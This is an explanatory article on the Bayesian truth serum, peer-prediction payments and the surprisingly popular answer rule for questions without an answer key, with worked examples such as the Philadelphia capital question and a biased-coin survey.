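# The Surprisingly Popular Answer and the Bayesian Truth Serum: Judging Answers That Cannot Be Checked

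## Why answers that cannot be checked are hard to score

The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer are two methods for questioning a group of people when no answer key exists. Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way of paying respondents. Roughly, a respondent earns more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to choose the group's verdict, which is whichever answer gets more votes than the group predicted. In both methods, each respondent gives a vote, which is their own answer, and a vote prediction, which is their estimate of the share of the group that will give each answer.

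Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 payment schemes for questions without an answer key and sorted the questions by who can observe the truth, and when. Only the patient in a drug trial knows whether she drank alcohol during it. If a government rejects a policy, no one can check an expert's forecast of its results. Some long-term forecasts can be checked only after everyone involved has died, and an expert who estimates the risk of a global catastrophe has little reason to expect a payment due after it. Prelec and colleagues add panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit, and disputes in law and history.

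Sometimes the outcome is known but still cannot be used to check an answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an admissions committee on which one member can effectively veto a candidate. If she rates a candidate badly, the candidate is rejected, so her rating matches the outcome however good the candidate was. In all these cases the person asking has only the reports themselves to work with, which is how *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) describes the general problem.

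### Scoring a forecast against a known outcome

When the truth does come out, proper scoring rules are a good way to score answers, and the methods for uncheckable questions borrow heavily from them. A proper scoring rule gives a probability forecast a score that is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports what she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the condition formally. S(P, Q) is the score a forecaster expects if she believes Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum.

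The logarithmic rule is one strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to a 1952 paper by Good. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This is always zero or negative, so the score works as a penalty, but an organiser can add a constant to every score and pay people money without changing their incentive.

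Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%. She might consider reporting 70% to look cautious, or 99% to look confident.

| Report of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score, given her 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.441 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.470 |

The last column weights the rainy score by 0.9 and the dry score by 0.1, and it is highest when she reports the 90% she believes. Reporting 70% would give her a better score on dry days, but she thinks those are rare, and it would lower her score too much on rainy days. Reporting 99% would barely raise her score when it rains and would lower it a lot when it doesn't.

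Some sensible-looking payments lack this property. If the organiser paid her in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would earn 0.82 on average by honestly reporting 90% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) but 0.90 by reporting 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

The organiser cannot tell which column of the table applies until somebody has seen whether it rained, and for a question in ethics nobody will ever know which column applies. A chance of checking is enough, however. Lehmann gives the example of experts who judge whether ten studies will replicate. A proper scoring rule still gives them an incentive to answer honestly as long as somebody may rerun at least one of the studies. He recommends using such a check wherever one is possible, because honesty is then the best policy regardless of what other respondents do, at least for people who care only about their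 average payment. If there is no chance of a check, the organiser needs something other than the outcome to score answers against.

### What happens when agreement earns the money

When the correct answer isn't known, the obvious alternative is to score each answer against the majority's, or against that of another respondent picked at random. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. The game got large numbers of pictures labelled cheaply. But scoring by agreement can discourage players from giving the better answer. Lehmann describes a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she doubts that her partner knows which kind it is.

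Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which the payment does more harm than losing a detail. A product is either good or poor, and before trying it, all the raters consider the two equally likely. This shared starting belief is called the common prior. Each rater then tries the product and has a good or bad experience. That experience is her private signal, meaning evidence that she has and others may lack. Raters have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one, and they all know these figures.

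A rater can use Bayes' rule to revise her prior after seeing her signal, weighting each possibility by how probable it made that signal. Among 100 good products and 100 poor ones, each tried once, the good products produce 15 bad experiences and the poor ones produce 55. So a rater who has a bad experience should lower her probability that the product is good from 50% to 15 in 70, or about 21%.

The organiser now pays her if her report matches the next rater's. She thinks the product is probably poor, but even poor products please people 45% of the time, and there is still a 21% chance that it is good. She therefore estimates the chance that the next rater will have a good experience as 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 54%. If she expects the next rater to be honest, she can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience than by reporting the bad one she had.

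Every rater with a bad experience can make the same calculation. If the product is poor, the organiser may therefore receive only good reports, even though 55% of raters had bad experiences.

Rewarding agreement does not always make people answer dishonestly. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that when there are two possible signals, honest reporting holds up if receiving either signal makes it more likely than not that another person received the same one. Someone with a common opinion usually meets this condition, but someone who knows her view is unusual does not, and hers may be the answer the organiser most needs. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists getting honest answers from people who believe they are in the minority as one of the field's two main challenges.

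In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody can do better by changing only her own. It is a Nash equilibrium for all the raters to report "good" whatever they experienced, because every pair of reports then matches, everyone collects the full payment, and no rater can gain by changing her report. In the example above, honest reporting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, because the raters with bad experiences would gain by reporting "good" instead.

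Miller and colleagues proposed a repair called the peer-prediction method, a name that now covers a family of methods that score one respondent's report against other respondents' reports instead of against the truth. In their version, instead of paying for a match, the organiser uses a rater's report to work out what someone with that experience should expect the next rater to report. He then scores this forecast against the next rater's report with a proper scoring rule, as a weather forecast is scored against the weather. If a rater honestly reports a bad experience, the organiser credits her with a forecast of 54% good and 46% bad, which earns −0.69 on average under the logarithmic rule. If she claims a good experience, he credits her with a forecast of 71% good and 29% bad, which is more optimistic than her experience justifies, and her average falls to −0.75. This makes honest reporting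 a Nash equilibrium.

To do the conversion, the organiser must know the prior and the two percentages. Lehmann considers this unlikely in most real applications, and it seems impossible for a question in philosophy, where nobody has measured how often a true theory strikes people as true. The Bayesian truth serum removes the requirement by asking respondents to predict how others will vote. The organiser can then learn what he needs from their predictions instead of having to know it beforehand.

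### How honest people can outvote the right answer

Suppose every respondent votes for the answer she thinks most likely. One could then choose the answer with the most votes. The classic argument for doing so is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

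The weak point is the assumption of independence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all observe the same body of evidence, not guilt or innocence itself. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads them all. Their errors are then correlated, meaning that respondents share the same mistakes, and adding respondents does not cancel them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, go further and argue that the two premises, the voters' competence and their independence, are in fundamental tension.

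Shared evidence can lead a majority to the wrong answer even when some voters have better evidence. Suppose a panel of 100 people must judge whether a painting is expensive, and all of them know that only one painting in ten is expensive. Some may also recognise something about the artist that suggests a high price. If the painting is expensive, 30% of the panel will notice such a sign, and if it is cheap, 2% will think they see one. By Bayes' rule, a person who notices the sign should put the chance of a high price at about 63%, and she votes "expensive". Everyone else puts it at about 7% and votes "cheap".

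When this panel sees an expensive painting, it votes "cheap" by 70 to 30, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. Each of the 70 was right to rely on the fact that expensive paintings are rare, but the vote counts that one fact 70 times, so the 30 people who had more information lose. Weighting the votes by confidence would make the result worse here, because the 70 are more confident than the 30. The vote still reveals the answer to anyone who knows that a cheap painting would have drawn about two votes for "expensive" rather than 30.

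Prelec and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked art professionals, most of them gallery managers, to price twentieth-century works. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, so the majority vote did worse than the average member. Their simpler example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the people who know that it isn't are in the minority.

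### Honest reports and correct verdicts

Discussions of these methods often treat getting people to report honestly and getting the right answer from honest reports as one problem. The product raters had the first problem. They hid their bad experiences, and no method of counting their identical "good" reports could have recovered that information. The painting panel had the second problem. Its members were already honest, so paying them to be honest would not have changed their votes.

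The Bayesian truth serum encourages honest answers by paying respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted and for accurate predictions of the vote. A person with a rare opinion therefore has no reason to expect to lose money by admitting it. The surprisingly popular rule assumes that votes are honest and tries to find the correct answer by comparing them with the predictions. For the painting, this means comparing its 30 votes with the number people expected.

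The surprisingly popular rule and the Bayesian truth serum can work together. Prelec and colleagues note that a respondent who wants a particular answer to win could predict dishonestly few votes for it, which would make its actual support look surprising, and they suggest truth-serum payments as a deterrent. But evidence for one method is not evidence for the other. An experiment might show that the payments make people more candid without showing whether surprisingly popular answers are true. The payments can also be used to encourage honesty about whether people like a painting, where no verdict is correct, while the surprisingly popular rule makes sense only if one of the answers is right, or at least better supported than the rest.

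Someone with a question whose answer cannot be checked could ask an AI system what experts will agree on, or which answer will be more common among experts than the experts expect.

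## Theory: how the Bayesian truth serum makes honesty pay

Under the Bayesian truth serum, a respondent's score depends on how the whole group votes and on how its members predicted it would vote, whereas a weather forecaster's score depends on whether it rains. Under certain assumptions, a respondent who expects the others to answer honestly will score highest, on average, by answering honestly too.

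### The formula

The organiser first calculates x_k, the share of the votes that each possible answer k received, and ȳ_k, the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For example, the geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%, while their ordinary average is 25%.

If a respondent votes for answer k and predicts the shares y₁, …, y_m for the m possible answers, her score is

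ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × [x₁ ln(y₁ / x₁) + … + x_m ln(y_m / x_m)]

The part before the plus sign is the information score. It is positive if her answer got more votes than the group predicted and negative if it got fewer. If 30% of the group votes for an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions is 20%, everyone who votes for it gets ln(1.5), or about +0.41.

The part in square brackets is the prediction score. It is zero if she predicted the vote perfectly and negative otherwise. If the vote splits 30 to 70, a prediction of 20 to 80 scores −0.03 and one of 5 to 95 scores −0.32. This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, applied to the vote instead of the weather. The organiser can use it because he can count the votes, even though he can't observe the truth.

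The organiser chooses the weight α, which must be positive because the information score depends on respondents' predictions, and a weight of zero would give them no reason to predict carefully. If α is 1, everyone's scores add up to zero because the average prediction score cancels the average information score. The payments then only move money between respondents, though the organiser can also pay a fixed fee for taking part.

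### Why people expect their own opinion to be underestimated

The formula rewards honest votes without measuring honesty. It does this only because a respondent who reasons by Bayes' rule treats her own opinion as evidence about other people's.

Suppose people generally expect about 10% of a group to hold some unusual opinion. Someone who holds it herself has learned of one more case, so she might raise her estimate to 18%. Someone who doesn't hold it might lower his to 9%. The woman with the unusual opinion expects 18% of the group to vote for it, but most of the group to predict 9%. She therefore expects the geometric mean of the predictions to be about 10%, and the opinion to turn out more common than predicted.

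But she expects the majority's answer to get fewer votes than people predict, with 82% voting for it and the predictions averaging about 89%. So although she is fairly sure she is in the minority, she expects to lose money by voting with the majority. If she were paid for agreeing with others, she would have an incentive to vote with the majority instead.

People seem to reason roughly this way. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's answers about themselves correlate with their estimates of how others will answer. They named this the false consensus effect and at first treated it as a bias, but Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) note in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* that it can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Baillon (2017) adds in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* that any bias involved would push estimates in the same direction as Bayes' rule, so it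 would help this kind of payment work.

### The coin example

Prelec illustrates the scoring with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads every time. Each member of a large group privately sees one toss and then reports what she saw.

Anyone who saw tails knows that the coin is fair, so she predicts that half the group will report tails. Anyone who saw heads thinks there is a one-third chance that the coin is fair, because the always-heads coin was twice as likely to produce heads. If the coin is fair, half the group will see tails, and if it isn't, nobody will, so she predicts that 1/3 × 1/2, or one-sixth, of the group will report tails.

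Now suppose the coin is fair and everyone is honest. Half the group report tails and predict 1/2 for tails, while the other half report heads and predict 1/6 for tails. The geometric mean of the predictions for tails is √(1/2 × 1/6), or 0.289, and the information score for tails is ln(0.5/0.289) = +0.55. For heads, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 5/6), or 0.645, and the score is ln(0.5/0.645) = −0.26.

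A respondent who saw heads would score higher by reporting tails if the coin is fair. But she thinks it is probably not fair, and if it always lands heads, she would be the only person reporting tails. In a group of 100, tails would then have a 1% share against a predicted 17%.

| What she reports after seeing heads | Score if the coin is fair (chance 1/3) | Score if it always lands heads (chance 2/3) | Average score |
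|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Tails | +0.55 | −2.81 | −1.69 |

In a larger group, a false report of tails would lower her score even more if the coin always lands heads. Someone who really saw tails doesn't face this risk, because she knows the coin is fair.

The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues could be used for the same coin with as few as two respondents and without predictions, because an organiser who knew the prior could calculate the one-sixth from a report of heads. For a real question, the organiser might estimate the prior from earlier data, as Baillon notes, but no such data exist for a question nobody has asked before. Under the truth serum, the respondents supply both the one-half and the one-sixth.

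### The three theorems

Prelec proved three results about the payments in very large groups. The main one is that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium for any positive α. If everyone else votes and predicts honestly, a respondent earns more on average by doing the same than by doing anything else.

In a large group, one respondent's vote has almost no effect on the vote shares, so she is predicting an outcome she can barely influence. The logarithmic rule that scores her prediction is strictly proper, which means she maximizes her expected score only by reporting the shares she expects.

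The proof for the votes relies on another way of describing the information score. Each member of the group considers the actual distribution of opinion more or less probable, and that probability might change if she learned that one more person holds opinion k. The information score of answer k is exactly the group's average of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

If the coin in the example is fair, half the group saw heads and put the probability that it is fair at 1/3. Learning that another toss landed tails would make them certain it is fair. This would triple their probability, and ln(3) is 1.10. The other half saw tails and were already certain, so their probability would stay the same, and ln(1) is 0. The average is 0.55, which is the score for tails.

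By choosing a vote, a respondent in effect chooses which piece of evidence to add to other people's beliefs, and the logarithmic rule scores the resulting forecasts. Suppose she holds opinion j. If she could also see another respondent's evidence, her belief would be that respondent's belief updated on j, because both started from the same prior. The logarithmic rule is proper, so she expects the highest score from the forecast she believes. She should therefore add j, which means voting honestly.

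Prelec also proves that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score than the honest one. Roughly, if people's votes depend less closely on what they saw, each vote carries less evidence about the group. In the coin example, before the coin is tossed, honest respondents can expect an average information score of about +0.16. If they all agreed to report heads and to predict that everyone would, each would score ln(1/1), or zero.

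The remaining theorem applies when α is 1. In the honest equilibrium, a respondent's total score is then the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. With a fair coin, the people who saw tails predicted the vote perfectly, so their total is +0.55. Those who saw heads lose another 0.29 for their predictions, which brings their total to −0.55. The gap is 1.10, or ln(3), because the people who saw tails gave three times as much probability to the actual distribution.

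Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, states as a corollary that if the distribution of opinion is enough to settle which answer is true, the scores rank respondents by the probability they gave to the truth. The coin example meets this condition because only a fair coin can produce an evenly split vote. The theorem alone doesn't show that a vote on an ethical question meets it.

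### Groups that are too small

The proof assumes that no single vote matters much and that the group's vote shares closely reflect the underlying distribution of opinion. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) show what can happen when these assumptions fail. In their example, three people have each had a good or a bad experience. There is a 70% chance that good experiences happen 80% of the time, and a 30% chance that they happen 10% of the time. Someone who had a good experience should estimate a 76% chance that another person also had one. Someone who had a bad experience should estimate a 34% chance that another person had a good one.

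If the other two are honest, a person with a good experience can expect a score of −0.45 for reporting it and +0.30 for reporting a bad one. In a very large group with the same beliefs, she could expect +0.19 for answering honestly and −0.24 for lying.

The incentive reverses because the formula estimates the whole vote from so few reports. When Prelec's formula for finite groups scores one of three people, it leaves out that person's answers and those of each of the other two in turn, so each calculation relies on the one person remaining. It also adjusts the remaining person's vote to avoid shares of zero. If the remaining person reports a good experience, the formula counts the share of good experiences as 67%, but that person predicted 76%. If the remaining person reports a bad experience, the formula counts the share of good experiences as 33%, and that person predicted 34%. In both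 cases, a good experience looks less common than predicted, and a bad one looks more common.

More respondents would solve the problem, but the number required depends on their prior beliefs. The organiser doesn't know those beliefs, so he can't be sure his group is large enough. Whatever the group's size, a respondent who predicts that nobody will give a particular answer gets an infinitely bad score if somebody does.

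### Opinions that say little about other people

The truth serum rewards honesty because respondents with different opinions make different predictions. Prelec recognised that this incentive almost disappears if the share of people giving each answer is already public knowledge. Suppose everyone has seen a poll of 1,000 people in which 600 said yes. If a respondent treats her own opinion as one more observation, she will predict 60.04% if her answer is yes and 59.94% if it is no. Almost everyone will predict the vote correctly, so both answers will have an information score close to zero, and lying will barely lower a respondent's score.

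Cvitanić and colleagues note that people may already know the distribution of some characteristics, such as gender. They suggest asking about gender together with something less familiar, such as preferred drink, and having respondents predict how common each combination is. Unless people already know how gender and taste in drinks are related, a respondent learns something new from her own combination.

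This problem could be smaller for an obscure philosophical question than for a famous one, since people who have read a survey of their colleagues' views learn little more about what their colleagues think from their own view. Baillon similarly expects his own method to work better for questions that respondents and those close to them have never asked themselves.

### When people with the same opinion draw different conclusions

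The proof also requires that people who give the same answer hold the same beliefs about everyone else. Prelec's example of how this can fail is an art show that attracts both experts and lay visitors. An expert and a lay visitor may both enjoy the show but draw different conclusions about how the other visitors felt.

In this invented example of how the payments can go wrong, 80% of the visitors are experts, and the show is equally likely to be challenging or conventional. Experts enjoy a challenging show 80% of the time and a conventional one 20% of the time. Lay visitors enjoy a challenging show 40% of the time and a conventional one 60% of the time.

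A lay visitor who enjoyed the show should conclude that it was probably conventional, and therefore that most experts disliked it. She expects "disliked it" to be the surprisingly common answer. If everyone else is honest, her average information score is −0.15 for saying that she enjoyed the show and −0.01 for saying that she didn't, so she scores higher by lying.

Prelec's remedy is to ask visitors about their expertise too. They choose among four answers, such as "I am a lay visitor and I enjoyed it", and predict the share of visitors who will give each one. Everyone who gives the same answer now has the same evidence. With the numbers above, the lay visitor's average information score becomes +0.01 if she answers honestly and −0.04 if she tells the highest-scoring lie.

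But the organiser has to know which differences between respondents matter. In a survey about free will, philosophers who hold the same opinion might draw different conclusions from it depending on where they trained, what they specialise in and whom they talk to. Each additional distinction multiplies the number of answers whose shares respondents have to predict, and Witkowski and Parkes observe that predictions become harder as the number of possible answers grows.

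### Different priors and other motives

The common prior is a strong assumption too. Baillon describes people who don't fit the theory because they see themselves as fundamentally different from everyone else. Someone with eccentric political views may take her own answer as a sign that others will answer differently. He also warns against using his method, which relies on similar assumptions, to ask about shameful behaviour, because people tend to underestimate how often others depart from social norms, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

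The theorems also assume that respondents care only about their scores. If someone could lose her job for answering honestly, a small payment is unlikely to persuade her to do so. And if she suspects that others will lie for the same reason, she can no longer rely on the assumption that everyone else is honest.

Finally, she has to believe that honesty will be rewarded, and few people could check this from the formula. According to Baillon, researchers did not explain the formula in most applications. In a survey of scientists about questionable research practices, John, Loewenstein and Prelec told respondents that the formula rewarded truthful answers and that they didn't need to understand how. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. It may well work, but if so, respondents are acting on trust in the researchers rather than on the calculation in the proof.

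### Relabelled answers and collusion

The formula treats the answers only as labels, so if everyone who meant yes voted no, and everyone who meant no voted yes, the scores would be the same as in the honest equilibrium. This swap is therefore an equilibrium too. According to Prelec, honesty is the only strict equilibrium, apart from such relabellings, in an infinitely large group.

Relabelling is probably not much of a threat in practice, because everyone would have to agree on the same swap and they would gain nothing by it. Baillon argues that the true answer is the first one that comes to mind and that respondents know this about each other, so honesty is the natural way for them to coordinate.

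Respondents who can make binding agreements are more of a concern, because the theorem about information scores covers only equilibria. Suppose everyone agrees to predict that 1% of the group will vote yes, and then everyone votes yes. Each person's information score is ln(1/0.01), or +4.6, and their prediction score is −4.6. If the prediction score is weighted by α = 0.1, each person's total score is 4.1. This isn't an equilibrium, because any member could do better by secretly predicting the vote correctly, but a group whose members trust each other might keep to the agreement.

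Setting α to 1 prevents this, because the scores of the whole group then always add up to zero, so the gain and the loss cancel. A smaller clique can still take money from everyone else. If its members share an opinion and all predict slightly too few votes for it, each loses very little prediction score, but together they lower the group's average prediction and raise their own information scores.

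### Honest answers from as few as three people

Later researchers changed the payments to relax one or more of these assumptions. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that makes honesty a strict equilibrium with three or more respondents. Respondents must still share a common prior, but the organiser doesn't have to know it.

The three respondents here are Ann, Bob and Cat. To score Ann's vote, the organiser starts with Bob's prediction of the share of yes votes, then raises it if Ann voted yes or lowers it if she voted no. The size of the change is the distance from Bob's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The organiser then scores the result as if it were Ann's forecast of Cat's vote. Ann also receives a score for her own prediction.

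In the earlier example of good and bad experiences, suppose that Ann had a good experience and Bob had a bad one. Bob predicts 34%. The organiser moves this up to 68% if Ann is honest and down to 0% if she lies. Ann doesn't know what Bob experienced, but if she did, she would put the chance that Cat had a good experience at 66%. The honest forecast is much closer to that. If Bob had a good experience, he predicts 76%, and the organiser moves this up to 100% if Ann is honest and down to 53% if she lies. Ann's own estimate would then be 80%, and the honest forecast is again closer.

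This always works, because Bob's prediction always lies between what Ann would believe after a good experience and what she would believe after a bad one. The organiser has to score the forecast with the quadratic rule. Under this rule, the expected loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the forecaster's belief, so a forecast closer to her belief is always better for her. The logarithmic rule doesn't have this property.

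Ann can expect 0.79 for an honest vote and 0.66 for a lie. Her total always lies between 0 and 2, even with a prediction of zero, so she never has to pay. The method's main drawback is that it works only for questions with two possible answers.

### Questions with more than two answers

In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) proposed a payment for small groups that allows any number of answers. The organiser pairs each respondent with another and pays her for her vote only if it matches the other person's. The payment is 1 divided by the share that the other person predicted for that answer, so a match pays more when the other person thought the answer was rare. She also receives a score for her own prediction.

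Suppose the question is whether a restaurant's service is slow, normal or fast. One of their numerical examples, applied to this question, gives the following beliefs.

| Service the diner had | Chance she gives to another diner having slow service | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Normal | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Fast | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A diner who had slow service thinks another diner most likely had normal service, so if the organiser paid her only for a match, she would report "normal". Under the new rule, a match on "normal" pays 1/0.6, because a person who had normal service sees a 60% chance that another diner did too. The slow-service diner puts that chance at 40%, so she expects 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, from reporting "normal". She sees a 30% chance that another diner had slow service, and a match on "slow" pays 1/0.3, so she expects 0.3/0.3, or 1, from reporting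 "slow". She expects 0.6 from reporting "fast", so the honest report brings her the most.

Honesty pays here because people who had slow service give a higher probability to slow service than anyone else does, and the same is true of the other two answers. Radanovic and Faltings's proof requires this condition, which seems plausible if everyone samples the same thing but can fail if people think others' observations are biased. Another drawback is that payments can become very large, since a match on an answer pays 100 if the other person predicted 1% for it.

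They also prove that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If respondents submit only votes, no payment rule can guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium for every set of beliefs they might hold. Asking for predictions as well isn't enough for questions with three or more answers if the vote and the prediction earn separate scores.

*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) then dropped the requirement about how people update their beliefs, while still allowing small groups and more than two answers. Prelec describes such a mechanism as penalising differences between the predictions of people who report the same answer.

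### Bets instead of predictions

Lehmann suggests that simple and intuitive payment schemes may be easier to test and apply. Baillon's Bayesian markets attempt to provide such a scheme for yes-or-no questions. Respondents vote and then decide whether to trade an asset at a randomly chosen price. They don't have to predict what share of respondents will give each answer.

Suppose the asset pays $1 for each percentage point of yes votes. People who voted yes may only buy it, and people who voted no may only sell it. They trade with the organiser, who sells to the yes voters only if a majority of the no voters also want to trade at that price, and buys from the no voters only if a majority of the yes voters also want to.

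Suppose people whose honest answer is yes expect 60% of the group to vote yes, and the others expect 40%. At any price between $40 and $60, the yes voters want to buy and the no voters want to sell, so trades take place. At $70, none of the yes voters want to buy, so the organiser won't buy from the no voters.

A person whose honest answer is yes thinks the asset is worth $60. If she votes no, she can only sell, and she would want to sell only above $60, but the organiser doesn't trade at those prices. If she votes yes, she can buy at prices between $40 and $60. Every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely, so her expected profit from voting yes is $2.

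A version of the market works with as few as four people, and if everyone agrees to give the same answer, they earn nothing because they have no one to trade with. But both the buyers and the sellers expect to profit, so the organiser has to subsidise them, which in the worst case could cost almost the full $100 per participant. A market also has only two sides, so it can't offer the four answers that Prelec's remedy for the art show requires to separate experts from lay visitors.

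Baillon and others have since extended the idea. In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (2024), Baillon, Peker and van der Zee design a market that makes it worthwhile for respondents to gather evidence when getting any takes effort or money. In *Follow the money, not the majority* (2025), Baillon, Tereick and Wang use the profits of buyers and sellers to decide whose view to trust on a statement that can never be verified.

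### Choice-matching

Cvitanić and colleagues kept the vote predictions but found a simpler way to use them. In their method, choice-matching, part of a respondent's payment depends on how accurately she predicted the vote, and the rest depends on how accurately the other people who gave her answer predicted it.

The woman with the unusual opinion, who expects 18% of the group to share it, thinks that others with the opinion will also predict about 18% and that everyone else will predict about 9%. She believes 18% is the better prediction, so she expects the people who share her opinion to score better. She should therefore vote honestly to be matched with them.

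The method works for small groups and for more than two answers, and the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. Respondents with the same opinion can have different beliefs, as long as, roughly speaking, their predictions are closer to each other than to those of people with different opinions. The organiser can also let most respondents skip the prediction and pay them only for the accuracy of predictions made by people who gave the same answer.

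A respondent gets nothing unless every possible answer has received at least one vote from somebody else. The survey therefore needs at least two more respondents than answers, and each answer must have a realistic chance of attracting an honest vote, which rules out continuous scales. The rule also has a benefit. If people with different opinions all give the same answer to hide their views, some other answer will get no votes and nobody will be paid. Any of them could then switch to the missing answer without losing anything, so the arrangement isn't a strict equilibrium.

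Another drawback of choice-matching is that its payments, unlike those in Prelec's original formula, don't in general rank respondents by the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinion. They do reward accurate predictions of the vote. An organiser who only wants honest answers doesn't need the ranking, but it matters more if the organiser also hopes to learn from the scores which respondents and answers are right.

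## Theory: when the surprisingly popular answer is the right one

To apply the surprisingly popular rule, the organiser calculates each answer's surprise gap, which is its actual share of the votes minus its average predicted share. If there are only two answers and one gets a larger share than predicted, the other's share must be smaller than predicted by the same amount. The organiser takes the answer with the positive gap as the group's verdict.

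### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

When Prelec and colleagues asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most said yes. They probably knew only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Both sides were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence would not have changed the result.

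But the yes voters expected almost everyone to agree with them, while the no voters expected to be outvoted. Together they predicted more yes votes than there were, so the surprisingly popular answer was no.

Prelec and colleagues use two possible worlds to explain why this comparison should lead to the truth. In one, Philadelphia is the capital, and perhaps 90% of people vote yes. In the other, it isn't, so the people who know the real capital vote no, and the yes vote drops to 60%. Yes wins a majority in both worlds, so the organiser can't tell from the winning side which world is the real one. But suppose people know these two percentages but not which world they live in. Their predictions of the yes vote will fall between 60% and 90%, say 80% on average. The actual yes vote is 60%, so no is more popular than predicted.

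McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, also considers the case where Philadelphia really is the capital. Then 90% would vote yes, more than the predicted 80% or so, and the rule would correctly choose yes. So the rule has no general preference for minority answers.

### Two questions with identical votes

Prelec and colleagues then compare the Philadelphia question with one that the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. They chose the figures so that the votes and confidences are the same for both questions. Two-thirds of respondents vote yes, yes voters are 2/3 sure of their answer, and no voters are 5/6 sure of theirs.

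| | Philadelphia (correct answer: no) | Columbia (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes under the common prior | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Actual share voting yes** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of yes voters** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| **Confidence of no voters** | **5/6** | **5/6** |
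| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average predicted yes share | 81% | 42% |

The confidences follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose 252 people answer the Philadelphia question, divided between the two worlds according to the prior, with 147 in the world where yes is correct and 105 in the world where no is. In the first world 140 people vote yes, and in the second 70 do. Voters don't know which world they are in. Of the 210 yes votes, 140 come from the world where yes is correct, so a yes voter should be 2/3 sure of her answer. Of the 42 no votes, 35 come from the world where no is correct, so a no voter should be 5/6 sure.

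To predict the vote, each respondent averages the share of yes votes in the two worlds, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is. A yes voter expects 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, which is 6/7. A no voter expects 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3, which is 5/7. Two-thirds of the group make the higher prediction and one-third the lower, so the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% vote yes, so no is the surprisingly popular answer.

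For Columbia, the same calculation gives predictions of 1/2 and 1/4, with an average of 42%. The actual yes vote is 25 percentage points higher, so the verdict is yes.

### Why votes and confidences are not enough

An organiser who collected only votes and confidences could not tell these two questions apart. Any formula he applied to that data would give the same answer to both questions and be wrong about one. The respondents in the example already reason perfectly, so neither better reasoning nor a larger group would help.

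Prelec and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any set of votes and confidences, and any answer that no respondent has completely ruled out, there is some prior and some pattern of evidence under which that answer is correct and people vote exactly as they did.

To find the prior chance of the correct answer, we divide each group's share of the vote by the probability that group gives to that answer, add the two ratios, and divide 1 by the total. If yes is correct, the yes voters, who are 2/3 of the total and give yes a probability of 2/3, have a ratio of 1. The no voters, who are 1/3 of the total and give yes a probability of 1/6, have a ratio of 2. The ratios add up to 3, so the prior chance of yes is 1/3, which gives the Columbia question. If no is correct, the ratios are 2 and 0.4, so the prior chance of no is 1/2.4, or 5/12, which gives the Philadelphia question.

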